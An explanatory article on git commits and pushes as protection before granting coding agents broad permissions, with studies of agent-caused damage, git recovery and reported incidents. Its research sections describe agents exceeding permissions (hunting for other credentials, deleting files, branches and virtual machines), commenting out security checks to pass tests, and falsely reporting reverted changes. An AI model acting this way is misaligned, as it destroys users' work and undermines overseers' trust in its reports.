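# Committing and pushing work before giving a coding agent broad permissions

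## What is at risk when a coding agent works unsupervised?

A coding agent is a program that lets a language model read and edit files and run commands to complete a software task. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two of the best known. A developer types a request in ordinary English, and the agent works on the project for minutes or hours, then leaves the changed code for the developer to review. An agent can delete a program with the same commands it uses to repair one, and sometimes it deletes something its user wanted to keep.

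To guard against this, developers can save their work with git, the standard program for recording versions of code, and send a copy to another machine. They can also take snapshots of whole folders or disks, restrict what the agent can access or change and which passwords it can find, and write more specific requests.

### One task, step by step

Suppose a developer is building a small web page where a hairdresser's customers can book appointments. The project is in a folder named `bookings`. Some of its tests fail, and the developer asks the agent to fix them.

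A coding agent's language model can only produce text. In *How coding agents work*, the programmer Simon Willison calls the software around the model a harness. The harness gives the model tools, such as ones for editing files and running terminal commands. To use a tool, the model writes a request in an agreed format, and the harness extracts the request from the text and carries it out.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agent handles a request. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, some standing instructions, a list of the tools and the name of the current folder. If the model returns a tool call, the harness executes it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final message instead, which can take hundreds of tool calls for a single request.

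For the request "fix the failing tests", Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives a plausible sequence of six steps. In the bookings project, the agent would run the tests, read the error (for example, that late appointments land on the wrong day), search for the files that handle dates, read them, edit one and run the tests again. Each step depends on the output of the one before, so the developer can't know in advance which commands will run. If the tests failed because of stale rows in a sample database, deleting the database and building a new one would look like a reasonable next step. The rows are easy to restore if a script generated them, but if somebody typed them in by hand, retyping them would take an afternoon.

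The harness normally runs under the developer's own user account, so the agent's commands have the same rights as the developer's. Anthropic writes, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." A sandbox narrows those rights with limits on file and network access that the operating system or a container enforces. Codex applies one by default, and according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, programs the agent starts, including git, inherit its limits. If the developer picks full access, the agent again has all the developer's rights. Even by default, Bolin points out, the sandbox covers only the terminal tool that Codex itself provides. Tools that a user adds through MCP servers, a standard kind of connector to outside services, have to enforce their own limits.

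### Why people stop approving each step

Making the agent ask before it acts is the obvious safeguard, but someone has to be there to answer. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (March 2026) describes a default that required a person to approve every file edit and terminal command, and acknowledges that nobody could start a large task and walk away. (Anthropic has since made a model the default reviewer of most actions.) When a person must approve every action, a task with a hundred commands means up to a hundred interruptions, and an overnight run stops at the first question until morning.

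Willison (2025) argues in *Designing agentic loops* that making an agent wait for a person at each attempt is tedious but, more importantly, makes the agent much less useful. Agents find solutions largely by trying things repeatedly. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* keeps three or four sessions going at once and checks in when he needs to, which would hardly be possible if each session kept stopping to wait for him.

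Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the share at 93%. Anthropic also reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and that 62% of users have at some time either switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" on a terminal command.

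These numbers need some care because Anthropic released them while promoting an automatic replacement for the prompts, and the 62% combines two very different degrees of trust. A high approval rate would also be expected if most commands are harmless, as Anthropic acknowledges. The difference in rejection rates is more telling. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but 3% of individual permission requests, though people may reject a plan as a matter of taste, which rarely happens with a single command. It is harder to discount the quarter of sessions that begin with no checks at all.

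OpenAI seems to expect its users to loosen the controls too. Its *Best practices* lists watching Codex step by step as a common mistake, along with giving Codex full permission to the computer before understanding the workflow.

### What broad permissions cover

Broad permissions let a coding agent act without asking a person first, with few or no technical limits on what it can reach. The risk extends well beyond the project folder, because the developer's account can usually change other projects, personal documents and settings files in the home folder. It can also use the network to download a missing package or upload a file. Google's *Manage agent permissions* treats access to project files, outside folders, sensitive data, other web domains and terminal commands as separate permissions. Without a sandbox, this separation gives little protection, because a single terminal command can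 do anything the other permissions cover.

Credentials (passwords, keys or tokens that give access to a system) extend an agent's reach the most. A developer's computer tends to hold many of them. Git may have a token for GitHub, a cloud provider's command-line tool saves a login after its first use, and a settings file in the project may contain a database password. An agent can use these without breaking into anything. If it runs the cloud tool's delete command, for example, the tool automatically uses the saved login.

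In an example Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, an agent met a login error partway through a task and began searching the computer's settings for other tokens. Anthropic classes this as overeager behaviour, where the agent pursues the user's goal further than the user would allow. It distinguishes this from honest mistakes, such as assuming a shared resource is a test copy. Neither involves an attacker, and a developer who leaves the agent unsupervised finds out about both afterwards.

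### Git in the bookings project

A repository is a project folder whose history git records in a hidden subfolder named `.git`. The working tree is the project's files as they currently exist on disk, including unfinished edits.

A developer records a version in two steps. First, `git add` puts chosen changes into the staging area, which holds them for the next version. Then `git commit` stores the staged changes as a commit, along with a message, an author and a time. A commit holds the complete version of each file it contains, as Syncfusion's *Recording Changes* explains, so restoring a file means retrieving a whole copy.

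Commits form branches, which are separate lines of work. The developer can have the agent fix the dates on a branch named `fix-dates`, then merge that branch into the main branch if the result is good.

All of this can happen on one laptop. A remote is a copy of the repository on another machine, and Willison, in *Using Git with coding agents*, names GitHub as the most popular place to keep one. `git push` sends only commits to the remote, so uncommitted edits stay on the laptop. `git clone` copies the repository onto any computer, with the current files and the full history.

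A commit also doesn't include every file in the folder. Git's *Recording Changes to the Repository* defines tracked files as those that were in the last commit or have been newly staged, and all others as untracked. Developers use a file named `.gitignore` to list untracked files that git should leave out, typically passwords, local data and files the program can regenerate. `git status` shows staged changes, unstaged changes and untracked files separately, as the guide *Three Trees* describes. Ignored files don't appear in the ordinary listing, so they are easy to forget.

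Here is the bookings folder on the evening before the agent starts:

| File | What it holds | State in git |
|---|---|---|
| `test_app.py` | The tests | Tracked, no changes since the last commit |
| `app.py` | The program, with three hours of new edits | Tracked, new edits not committed |
| `import_csv.py` | A script from this afternoon | Untracked |
| `dev.db` | Sample appointments, typed in by hand | Ignored |
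| `.env` | The password of the live database | Ignored |

### Three kinds of loss

If the agent ruins `test_app.py`, the developer can restore the committed version from git. People who write about agents often have this case in mind. *How We Think About Permissions*, from the makers of the coding agent Amp, claims that version control eliminates any damage from unwanted file edits. Anthropic lets file edits inside the project folder skip its automatic safety check, partly because developers can review them through version control. Willison writes that "everything in git can always be undone".

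This is close to true for committed work but not for `app.py`, because the evening's three hours of edits exist only in the working tree, and git can restore only the version from before them. Willison's advice on recovering lost code is narrower than his slogan, and covers code that someone has committed or set aside with `git stash`, a command for storing unfinished changes.

Git cannot restore local files that aren't in any commit. In the project, these are `import_csv.py`, `dev.db` and `.env`. Outside it, they include family photographs, a tax return and the unfinished work in every other project on the disk. A backup or snapshot helps, as does a sandbox that keeps the agent out of those places.

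The `.git` folder is also at risk. It is an ordinary folder on the same disk, so a command that deletes `bookings` also deletes the project's entire history unless a copy exists elsewhere. By default, Codex makes `.git` read-only for the commands it runs, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Full access removes that protection along with the rest of the sandbox.

An agent can also affect systems outside the computer, and copies of local files can't reverse those effects. Claude Code makes restore points of the files it edits, but Anthropic warns that these can't cover databases, deployments or other remote systems. In cases from Anthropic's internal log, one agent deleted remote git branches after misreading an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and another attempted migrations (changes to a database's structure) on a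 production database, which a live service depends on. Willison (2025) quoted a developer who liked to give his agents more and more freedom. He gave one access to his production systems on Google Cloud, and it promptly wiped a database password and locked his network.

Some of these accidents are much harder to recover from than others. Any clone that still has the deleted branches can push them back. A wiped password has to be replaced, perhaps with an outage in the meantime. A deleted database can be recovered only if whoever runs it kept a backup, and the owner of a leaked token has to cancel it and issue another. The deleted branches also show that an agent can damage a remote if it can use the developer's login. For the bookings project, the serious risk is the password in `.env`, which opens the database with the hairdresser's real appointments. The useful precaution is to keep that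 password away from the agent.

### Commit and push, then widen the permissions

The developer commits everything worth keeping, pushes it to a remote, and only then gives the agent broad permissions. The order matters because an agent can run a damaging command seconds after the request, and a commit made after that records the damaged files. In the example, the developer commits and pushes the edits to `app.py` and the new `import_csv.py`. If the agent then deletes the whole folder, the developer can recover both files with `git clone`. The practice does not protect `dev.db`, `.env`, or the live database.

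Of the two steps, vendors tend to recommend committing. OpenAI's setup guide for Codex suggests "creating Git checkpoints before and after each task", meaning commits. *Agent approvals & security* asks users to keep `git status` clean before they delegate, so that they can isolate and revert the agent's changes more easily. Codex also checks at launch whether the folder is under version control, and recommends read-only access if it isn't. *AI agent coding for ESP-IDF workshop*, from the chip maker Espressif, advises developers to understand or commit their existing changes first, so that the new task doesn't get mixed up with unfinished work.

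None of these three guides tells readers to push before the agent starts. A blog post by Entire, a company whose tool ties agents' sessions to git history, comes closer by giving the agent a standing instruction to commit and push each change before starting the next. The agent does the pushing, so it needs working access to the remote. The other guides mainly cover bad edits, which a local commit is enough to undo, but a local commit doesn't help if the folder or disk is lost.

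## How often do coding agents destroy work?

The value of a pushed commit depends partly on how often agents destroy something. Researchers have studied this by collecting users' complaints, reading logs of ordinary sessions, and giving agents test projects that contain something easy to break. Their results range from eleven serious accidents in some twenty thousand sessions to harm in more than half of test runs. Most of that difference comes from where they looked and what they counted.

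### Complaints on GitHub

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) studied accidents that users had reported publicly in GitHub issues. It began with 16,586 issues from the repositories of 13 coding tools and models, including Claude Code. Three language models voted on which issues described a safety failure, which left 789. Three people read those and removed setup errors, harmless bugs and feature requests presented as safety concerns, leaving 547 confirmed incidents.

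The first author drew up a list of failure types for sorting the incidents, based on earlier research and 118 of the issues. Two more annotators practised on 100 issues, then independently labelled trial sets of 30 and 39. Their agreement with the first author, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 1 is perfect), was 0.93 and 1.00. The three then labelled the remaining issues and settled disagreements by discussion. The counts overlap because an incident could get several labels.

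The most common failure, in 221 incidents, was breaking an explicit instruction. Another 134 incidents involved destructive operations, which Al Hasan and Biswas define as irreversible commands that delete data, code or system files without authorization. In 100, the agent got around an access rule or a permission limit. In 86, it claimed to have done something without any evidence that it had. One user told Claude Code not to modify any existing code, but it changed a configuration file. It then reported that it had reverted the file and that git showed no changes, but the changes were still there. A developer can check such a report by running `git diff` personally.

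The researchers also graded each incident's severity from 1 to 5. Level 1 is a trivial style problem, level 2 makes the code harder to maintain, and level 3 is silent damage, such as commenting out security checks so that the tests pass. Level 4 is severe damage that can be repaired with a lot of manual work, and level 5 is immediate and irreversible damage. In one level 5 case, an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code over an eight-hour session and added 555 that didn't work. In another, an agent set up a $375-a-month database for 35 megabytes of data, and the user found out six months later from a $2,400 bill.

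Of the 547 incidents, 326 (60%) were rated high or critical, with 176 at level 4 and 150 at level 5. The incidents included 411 that degraded a running system, 170 that lost data, 101 that led to a security breach and 48 that cost money. The categories don't separate data that a commit could have restored from data that it couldn't, which is what a developer deciding whether to commit would most like to know.

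Over 65% of the incidents arose while the agent was fixing bugs or doing setup and configuration. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude at one point that the risk of catastrophic failure grows directly with the agent's freedom to change its environment. This is plausible, since an agent that only reads files has little opportunity to delete them. But the counts can't establish it, because people may ask for bug fixes more often than for documentation. Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge in their limitations that they can't estimate the risk of any task from a collection made up only of failures.

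The severity grades are slightly better evidence because they don't depend on how popular each task is. About 65% of bug-fixing failures and 68% of setup failures were graded level 4 or 5, while more than half of documentation and optimization failures were graded level 3 or below.

The 16,586 figure counts complaints, and someone whose session went well has no reason to file one. Dividing 547 by 16,586 gives about 3%, but that is also not the rate at which agents cause harm.

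### Logs of ordinary sessions

Calculating how often coding agents destroy work requires records of uneventful sessions as well as destructive ones. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. Developers had made the logs public, mostly with SpecStory, which exports chat histories, and otherwise with Entire's session-logging tool. Claude Code accounts for 6,648 of the sessions, the code editor Cursor for 3,234 and Codex for 517. Many of the rest don't record which agent the developer used, and the SpecStory logs don't record the model.

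The researchers had GPT-5.4 read each session and pick out episodes where the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. A second pass discarded almost half the candidates for lack of evidence and kept 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of those and judged 93% genuine.

In 90.5% of the episodes, the developer lost only time and trust. In another 1,361 episodes (8.4%), the agent did damage that was easy to reverse, such as breaking a build. In eleven episodes, the damage was hard to reverse. For example, agents made a release final before anyone had confirmed it, rewrote a repository's history and lost uncommitted edits, or installed older versions of core packages in an environment for training models. Five of the eleven affected systems outside the project, and only one mainly affected the code or the task at hand, where a local commit helps most.

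Eleven episodes in 20,574 sessions is about one per 1,900 sessions. Easily reversed episodes averaged about one per 15 sessions, although a single session may contain several.

A few labeling errors could substantially change the figure of one in 1,900. GPT-5.4 assigned the severity labels, and in a sample of 100, its labels matched the experts' verdict 64% of the time. The experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. If just 1% of the 1,361 "easily reversed" episodes belonged in the worse group, that group would grow from eleven episodes to about 25. Errors in the other direction could remove several of the eleven.

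The count also leaves out any damage that the developer repaired without comment or discovered after the session ended. A developer was usually present, sending a median of three messages per session in a code editor and five in a terminal. Tang and colleagues warn against reading the low damage figures as proof that agents are safe, because developers were catching problems as they arose. In 91% of the episodes that the log shows were resolved, the developer had to object first.

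Developers tend to delegate larger pieces of work in terminal sessions, so these sessions give some idea of what happens with less supervision. There, 31% of damaging episodes affected the state of the whole project, such as its branches or deployments, and 8% affected outside systems, compared with 13% and 2% in code editors. For an agent left running overnight, the rate of damage is probably higher than one in 1,900.

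Breaking an explicit instruction is the most common failure in both the logs (38% of episodes) and the GitHub complaints (40% of incidents). The GitHub incidents are far more severe, as one would expect if people mostly post there after something terrible has happened.

### Tests with something to break

Results from a benchmark, or fixed set of test tasks, don't depend on who complains, because the researchers can inspect every run. For *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 tasks in which an agent could finish the job properly or go beyond what the user had asked for. In one, the user casually asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are junk, two belong to the project, and the last, `.env.old`, is the only copy of a live system's credentials. A careful agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6,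 deleted all five. Three of the four agents in the test deleted `.env.old`. Like `.env` in the bookings project, that file would probably not be in any commit.

A run counted as overeager if the agent changed something the request didn't authorize, or read sensitive places such as the folder that holds login keys. The researchers classified runs by applying fixed rules to logs of the agent's actions and copies of its working folder from before and after the run. They included a task only if a scripted reckless run would set off more of its traps than a scripted careful one.

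They made about 7,500 runs, covering four agents and six models. Three of the models ran in every agent, with these rates of overeager behaviour:

| Agent | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Codex | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| OpenHands (open source) | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

The same model, Sonnet 4.6, overstepped in 1.1% of runs inside OpenHands and 27.7% inside Claude Code. Qu and colleagues attribute this to the harness, since OpenHands asks before continuing and the other three harnesses are more permissive. This caution doesn't seem to have hurt task completion much. OpenHands completed 75% of its tasks, compared with 70% to 74% for the others, though the OpenHands figures leave out some runs that timed out.

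Much of this behaviour does not involve lost work. In a repeat of the test, Claude Code and OpenHands went too far in none of the runs on tasks built around destroying data, Codex in 2.7% and Gemini CLI in 12.8%. Exposing personal data and overreaching in configuration files were far more common. On clean-up requests, however, Gemini CLI went too far in 36% of runs and OpenHands, despite its low overall rate, in 20%. The rules for flagging runs were also somewhat too strict. When people reviewed 50 runs, they agreed with 19 of the 25 that the rules had flagged, and the mistakes all involved a single type of task.

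Qu and colleagues found that the wording of the request also mattered. They ran 76 tasks with and without a paragraph stating what the user consented to. Claude Code running GLM-4.6 never overstepped with the paragraph, but did in 17.1% of tasks without it. For Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 3.9% with the paragraph and 15.8% without it. These tasks were hand-picked, however. In the full set of 500, where several other features also varied, the gap for GLM-4.6 between explicit limits and no stated limits was only 2.6 percentage points. The paragraph clearly had an effect in the small set, but the size of that effect in everyday use is unknown.

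Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *SABER*, report far higher rates of harm. Their benchmark has 716 tasks, each in a disposable container with source code, settings and a git history. In 289 of them, someone has hidden malicious instructions in the project, so they measure resistance to attack. The other 427 involve no attacker, and they come in two groups:

- In 186 tasks, the request is reasonable but one way of carrying it out is dangerous. An agent might reset a whole database, for example, when a small migration would do.
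- In 241 tasks, a README file, a code comment or a setting shows that the obvious approach is unsafe here. Resetting a database may be routine on a developer's laptop and a catastrophe on a live system.

They tested 13 models. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, causing harm in 54.7% of runs overall, 60.2% of runs where a dangerous shortcut was available, and 63.1% of runs where the project contained a warning. The averages across all models for those two groups were 68.3% and 82.5%. GPT-5.4 caused harm in 63.9% of runs overall, and DeepSeek-R1, the worst, in 84.7%.

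These percentages cover more than destroyed work. Hu and colleagues counted a run as harmful if any command matched a list of unsafe patterns for the task, or if the agent destroyed files, leaked sensitive data or changed access rights. A language model could add violations that the rules had missed but couldn't remove any. One of their examples of a dangerous choice is making every file in a folder writable by everybody to get past a permission error, which is bad practice but doesn't destroy work. The rates also leave out runs in which the model failed at the task or refused without good reason. As a share of all runs, the figure for Opus 4.6 falls from 54.7% to about 47%.

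The models ran in a simple harness that the researchers had written. When they tried two other harnesses on 100 of the tasks, the average rate barely changed (70.5%, 67.8% and 68.0%). This is compatible with the OpenHands result, though the two seem to conflict, if what matters is whether a harness stops to ask and other differences between harnesses have little effect. Al Hasan and Biswas looked more closely at 15 of their incidents and attributed nine to the model and six to the software around it.

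In 9% of Opus 4.6's harmful runs in SABER, the model recognized the danger only after it had done the damage. A warning at that stage is useful mainly to a developer who already has a copy of the work, such as a pushed commit.

AI companies run tests of this kind before they release a model. The blogger bayesiansapien (2026) reports that with GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, a score for avoiding destructive actions rose from 0.86 to 0.90. A score for "perfect reversion", which means undoing the model's own changes without destroying the user's, rose from 0.18 to 0.52. If that score is the share of test cases passed, GPT-5.5 still failed nearly half of them. A developer who committed everything beforehand depends less on the model's ability to undo its changes safely.

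GPT-5.6 seems to have been a step back. In its system card, the document released with the model, OpenAI writes that it is more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent in coding tasks, including by taking actions nobody asked for, "though absolute rates remain low." In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of the model, substituted three other virtual machines for the ones it had permission to delete. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, called the results on accidental data destruction "a scary place to see performance going backwards." OpenAI has little reason to invent a finding that its newer model oversteps more often, so that finding is easier to believe than the assurance that absolute rates are low.

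### From these figures to a developer's own risk

The GitHub incidents can't be included in an overall estimate of the chance that an agent destroys something in a given session, because there is no count of sessions.

The benchmarks give a rate of harm, but only for tasks chosen because they contain a trap. To estimate the rate in ordinary work, we would need to know how often it contains such traps. Suppose an agent falls into 10% of them. If one session in 20 has a trap, the agent causes harm in one session in 200. If only one session in 500 has a trap, the agent causes harm in one session in 5,000. Both trap frequencies are invented, and the benchmarks provide no evidence for one over the other.

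The studies also define harm differently. If an agent loosened a file permission and the developer never noticed, Hu and colleagues would count it, but Tang and colleagues would not, because nobody objected.

Any combined number would also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's reported results improved with GPT-5.5 and then worsened with GPT-5.6. A model's name doesn't determine its behaviour either, since one name can cover more than one version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update to the system card, distinguishes the July version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which Codex users kept, from an August version for ChatGPT. In the session logs, Tang and colleagues found that episodes per developer message became rarer between February 2025 and April 2026, but that broken instructions made up a growing share of them.

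A developer can still work out what a small risk would mean over time. Take a purely hypothetical rate of one destructive accident in every 1,000 sessions. The chance of getting through one session safely is 0.999. The chance of getting through two is 0.999 × 0.999, or about 0.998, and for *n* sessions it is 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one accident is whatever remains:

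1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the risk per session and *n* is the number of sessions.

Someone who starts four sessions a day, 250 days a year, runs 1,000 sessions a year. At the hypothetical rate, the chance of a year without an accident is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.37, so the chance of at least one accident is about 63%. The table shows the same calculation for other numbers of sessions and for a hypothetical rate ten times lower.

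| Sessions | Chance of at least one accident if *p* is 1 in 10,000 (hypothetical) | Chance if *p* is 1 in 1,000 (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 5,000 | 39% | 99.3% |

The last row represents roughly a year's work for a team of five. Even at the lower rate, the team would have about a 40% chance of an accident in that time. Each member could still work for months without seeing one and reasonably conclude that the agent was safe.

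The formula assumes that sessions are independent, which isn't quite true. In the logs that Tang and colleagues studied, a session with at least one episode of any kind was followed by another such session in the same repository 52% of the time, compared with 34% after a trouble-free session. If destructive accidents cluster in the same way, the average number of accidents stays the same, but some projects have several and more projects have none. Pushing a commit before each session doesn't change these odds, but it limits how much work an accident can destroy.

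## What does a commit save, and what does a push add?

A commit and a push protect against different accidents. What git writes to disk, and when, helps explain which ones.

### How git stores a commit

Suppose the bookings developer writes a new file, `prices.py`, and runs `git add prices.py`. Git compresses the file's contents and saves them in `.git/objects` as a blob, git's word for the contents of a file without its name. Git finds the blob by its hash, normally a 40-character string computed from the contents. Git also writes the path `prices.py` and the hash into the staging area, the file `.git/index`.

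`git commit` then adds tree objects and a commit object. A tree lists the files in one folder, with the hash of each file's blob. The commit object contains the hash of the top folder's tree, the hash of the previous commit, and the author, time and message. An unchanged file keeps its hash, so each commit can describe the whole project without storing every file again.

Git finds the newest commit through the branch, which is little more than a text file containing that commit's hash. For the branch `main`, the file is `.git/refs/heads/main`, and git updates it at every commit on the branch. Git's *Maintenance and Data Recovery* explains that git sometimes gathers these references into a single file, `packed-refs`. `HEAD` is git's name for the commit the developer is working from, normally the latest one on the current branch.

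If the agent ruins `prices.py` after the developer has committed it, the blob in `.git/objects` is unchanged, and `git restore prices.py` writes its contents back to the working tree. If the agent commits the ruined version, git stores it as a new blob in a new commit, and the good version stays in the previous one.

Deleting `.git` removes the blobs, trees, commits and branches. Any files left in the working tree then have no history.

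### What each accident destroys

Suppose the developer starts the agent without tidying up first. The project has one branch, `main`, and the work is in six different states:

- `test_app.py` is in Monday's commit, which the developer has pushed to GitHub.
- `prices.py` is in Tuesday's commit, which exists only on the laptop.
- `dates.py` has an edit that the developer has staged but not committed.
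- `app.py` has three hours of edits that the developer hasn't staged.
- `import_csv.py` is untracked.
- `dev.db`, the sample database, is ignored.

In the table, "kept" means the work is still in place or `git restore` can bring it back. "In `.git` only" means the work is gone from the folder and the branch, but git still stores the contents and the developer can recover them with some effort.

| What happens | Pushed commit | Local commit | Staged edit | Unstaged edit | Untracked file | Ignored database |
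|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `git restore .` | Kept | Kept | Kept | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| `git reset --hard` | Kept | Kept | In `.git` only | Lost | Usually kept | Usually kept |
| `git reset --hard HEAD~1` | Kept | In `.git` only | In `.git` only | Lost | Usually kept | Usually kept |
| `git clean -fdx` | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Lost | Lost |
| Deletion of the files but not `.git` | Kept | Kept | Kept | Lost | Lost | Lost |
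| Deletion of the whole folder | On GitHub | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Forced push of an older commit | On the laptop only | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |

`git restore .` replaces the tracked files in the current folder with their staged versions. For a file with nothing newly staged, that is the last committed version. An agent trying to be careful could easily do damage with this command. If it makes a bad change to `app.py` and runs `git restore app.py` to undo it, the developer's three hours of edits are lost too, because git doesn't record who wrote uncommitted lines. `git restore --staged --worktree .` also discards the staged edit to `dates.py`.

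`git reset --hard` sets both the staging area and the tracked files to a chosen commit, or to `HEAD` if the command doesn't specify one. `HEAD~1` means the commit before `HEAD`, which here is Monday's. According to Git's documentation, the command also removes tracked files that the chosen commit doesn't contain, so resetting to Monday's commit would delete `prices.py`. Untracked files normally survive, but the documentation warns that a hard reset may overwrite them. An older version said more specifically that the command deletes untracked files that are in the way of tracked ones. If Monday's commit had contained a file named `import_csv.py`, the untracked script of that name would be lost.

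`git clean` does roughly the reverse, removing untracked files and leaving tracked ones alone. By default, it refuses to run without `-f` (or `-n`, which only lists what it would remove). The `-d` option also removes untracked folders, and `-x` also removes ignored files. Git's documentation suggests `-x` for removing build products, which a program can regenerate. An agent that can't fix a build error might well try it, and in this project it would delete `dev.db` and the password file `.env`. Git leaves an untracked folder alone if it contains its own git repository, unless the command includes `-f` twice.

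To start fresh, an agent may run `git reset --hard` and then `git clean -fdx`. Together they destroy nearly everything the developer has done since the last commit, as they are designed to do.

### Recovering commits that git has dropped

Suppose the agent runs `git reset --hard HEAD~1` and removes the latest commit from `main`. The commit object is still in `.git/objects`, but no branch leads to it, and few people would know its 40-character hash.

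Git's reflog, stored in `.git/logs`, records each commit that `HEAD` has pointed to. Running `git reflog` lists the reset and, just below it, Tuesday's commit with a shortened hash. The developer can then put that commit back on a branch with `git branch rescue <hash>`. *Maintenance and Data Recovery* demonstrates this by removing two commits from a branch with a reset, then recovering both with one new branch, since the later commit points to the earlier one. A reset also saves the previous position as `ORIG_HEAD`, so `git branch rescue ORIG_HEAD` works too if no later operation has replaced `ORIG_HEAD`.

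Many guides suggest a second hard reset, back to the lost commit. This works, but it destroys any uncommitted edits made in the meantime. Creating a branch at the lost commit avoids that loss. Packt's *Other recommendations* advises committing or stashing current work before any recovery attempt.

If the reflog is gone, `git fsck --full` can search the object store and list dangling objects, which are objects that nothing else points to. The developer can recover a dangling commit just by creating a branch at it. The staged edit to `dates.py` is harder to find, because `git add` saved its contents as a blob and the reset removed the index entry that connected the blob to a filename. The developer has to look through the unnamed blobs one at a time. Atlassian's *Git titanium armor* shows a faster way to find a file lost at a known time, by looking for an object saved at that minute and printing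 it with `git show`.

The unstaged edits to `app.py`, the untracked script and the database were never in `.git/objects`, so none of these methods can find them.

The reflog also has gaps. Git deletes a branch's own reflog along with the branch, and the reflog doesn't help with a dropped stash entry, as Wizard Zines' *the reflog* points out. The last resort for recovering a dropped stash entry is `git fsck`.

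Dropped work doesn't last forever either. By default, reflog entries expire after 90 days, or after 30 days if the current branch no longer leads to the commit, according to donnyaw's *Recovery Techniques*. Git's automatic clean-up later removes old objects that nothing refers to. The default age is two weeks for objects that the reflog doesn't protect, such as the blob from `dates.py`, although *Maintenance and Data Recovery* gives it as a few months. The clean-up starts only once a repository has around 7,000 loose objects or more than 50 packfiles (compressed bundles of objects), so a small project may keep unused objects much longer.

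An agent can also cause Git to delete recoverable work sooner. For a corrupted repository, donnyaw suggests `git gc --prune=now`, which immediately deletes dangling objects that the reflog doesn't protect. A developer who has just lost work should search for it before letting an agent repair the repository.

### The deletion of 48,218 files

All of these recovery methods need `.git`. In September 2026, a developer on Reddit described an accident that destroyed most of it.

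The developer had a collection of programs on a Windows computer for analysing historical stock-options data. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that the developer told Claude Code to make eleven repairs, working and testing on copies and leaving the working files alone. Ten went smoothly. The eleventh involved rebuilding the "mirror", a copy of the project used for testing.

An existing script, `build_mirror.py`, couldn't refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to clear out the old one. The old mirror contained 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions. A junction is a Windows folder that looks normal but leads to another folder on the same computer, and these led to the live project. A clean-up script has to recognize junctions and not follow them, or it will delete the files in the folders they lead to.

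The agent's script included a safeguard, but accounts differ on how it failed. Volný's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* describes a check for symbolic links, a similar kind of pointer, that didn't catch junctions. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that the script protected the junctions themselves but not the folders inside them. In both accounts, the script reached the live project and deleted files there.

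The script's log recorded 55,550 deletions in 103 seconds. Subtracting the 7,332 files in the old mirror leaves 48,218, which the developer took to be live files. The agent then wrote, "Craig — stop and read this. I broke something." The script had already finished, so it was too late for anyone to intervene.

The deleted folders included `.git/objects`, `.git/refs` and `.git/logs`. Without `objects`, git had no file contents, trees or commits, and `git fsck` would have had nothing to search. Without `refs` and `logs`, it had no branches and no reflog. The index survived, so git could still list 7,221 paths with a hash for each, but the blobs those hashes referred to no longer existed.

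Commenters on Reddit mostly blamed the developer for not pushing to GitHub, and the developer admitted not using it properly. A push would have helped, but probably less than the commenters assumed. The index listed 7,221 tracked files, while the script had deleted 48,218 live files. If all the deleted files belonged to that repository, at least 40,997 were untracked files, ignored files or git's own files inside `.git`. The developer could have recovered only the tracked files and their history from an up-to-date remote, though these may have been the most valuable part.

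The only source for the story is that one Reddit post, which has since disappeared. News sites in at least five languages retold the same account, so their agreement adds little evidence. Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss. According to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, bir geliştiricinin tüm çalışmasını sildi*, there is no firm information on how many files the developer got back.

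Developers can be mistaken about what destroyed their work. In March 2026, a developer blamed Claude Code for repeatedly resetting a project and wiping out uncommitted edits. The developer later posted a correction, quoted in a Hacker News thread, saying the cause was a tool they had built and left running, which hard-reset the folder at regular intervals to match the remote. The evidence against the agent looks stronger in the September case, since the agent reportedly wrote that it had made the mistake and the script kept a log, but both details come only from the developer involved.

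### The loss of a 700 GB home directory

A month earlier, a developer, Sebastien Guillemot, lost far more data but recovered most of it. On 26 August 2026 he posted that Claude had run a delete command on his home directory, the folder that contains a user's own files and settings. "It's all gone," he wrote in the post, which Campbell (2026) reproduced.

Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* gives a fuller account. Guillemot's agents kept leaving junk in `/tmp`, the folder for temporary files. He asked Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, for a script that would give each agent its own folder there and empty it afterwards. Fable proposed checking for running agents before deleting anything, and Guillemot told it that the code was far too complicated. Fable then started a second copy of itself to look for flaws in the script. Anthropic's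 software flagged the work as risky and switched models, first to Opus 5 and then to the older Opus 4.8.

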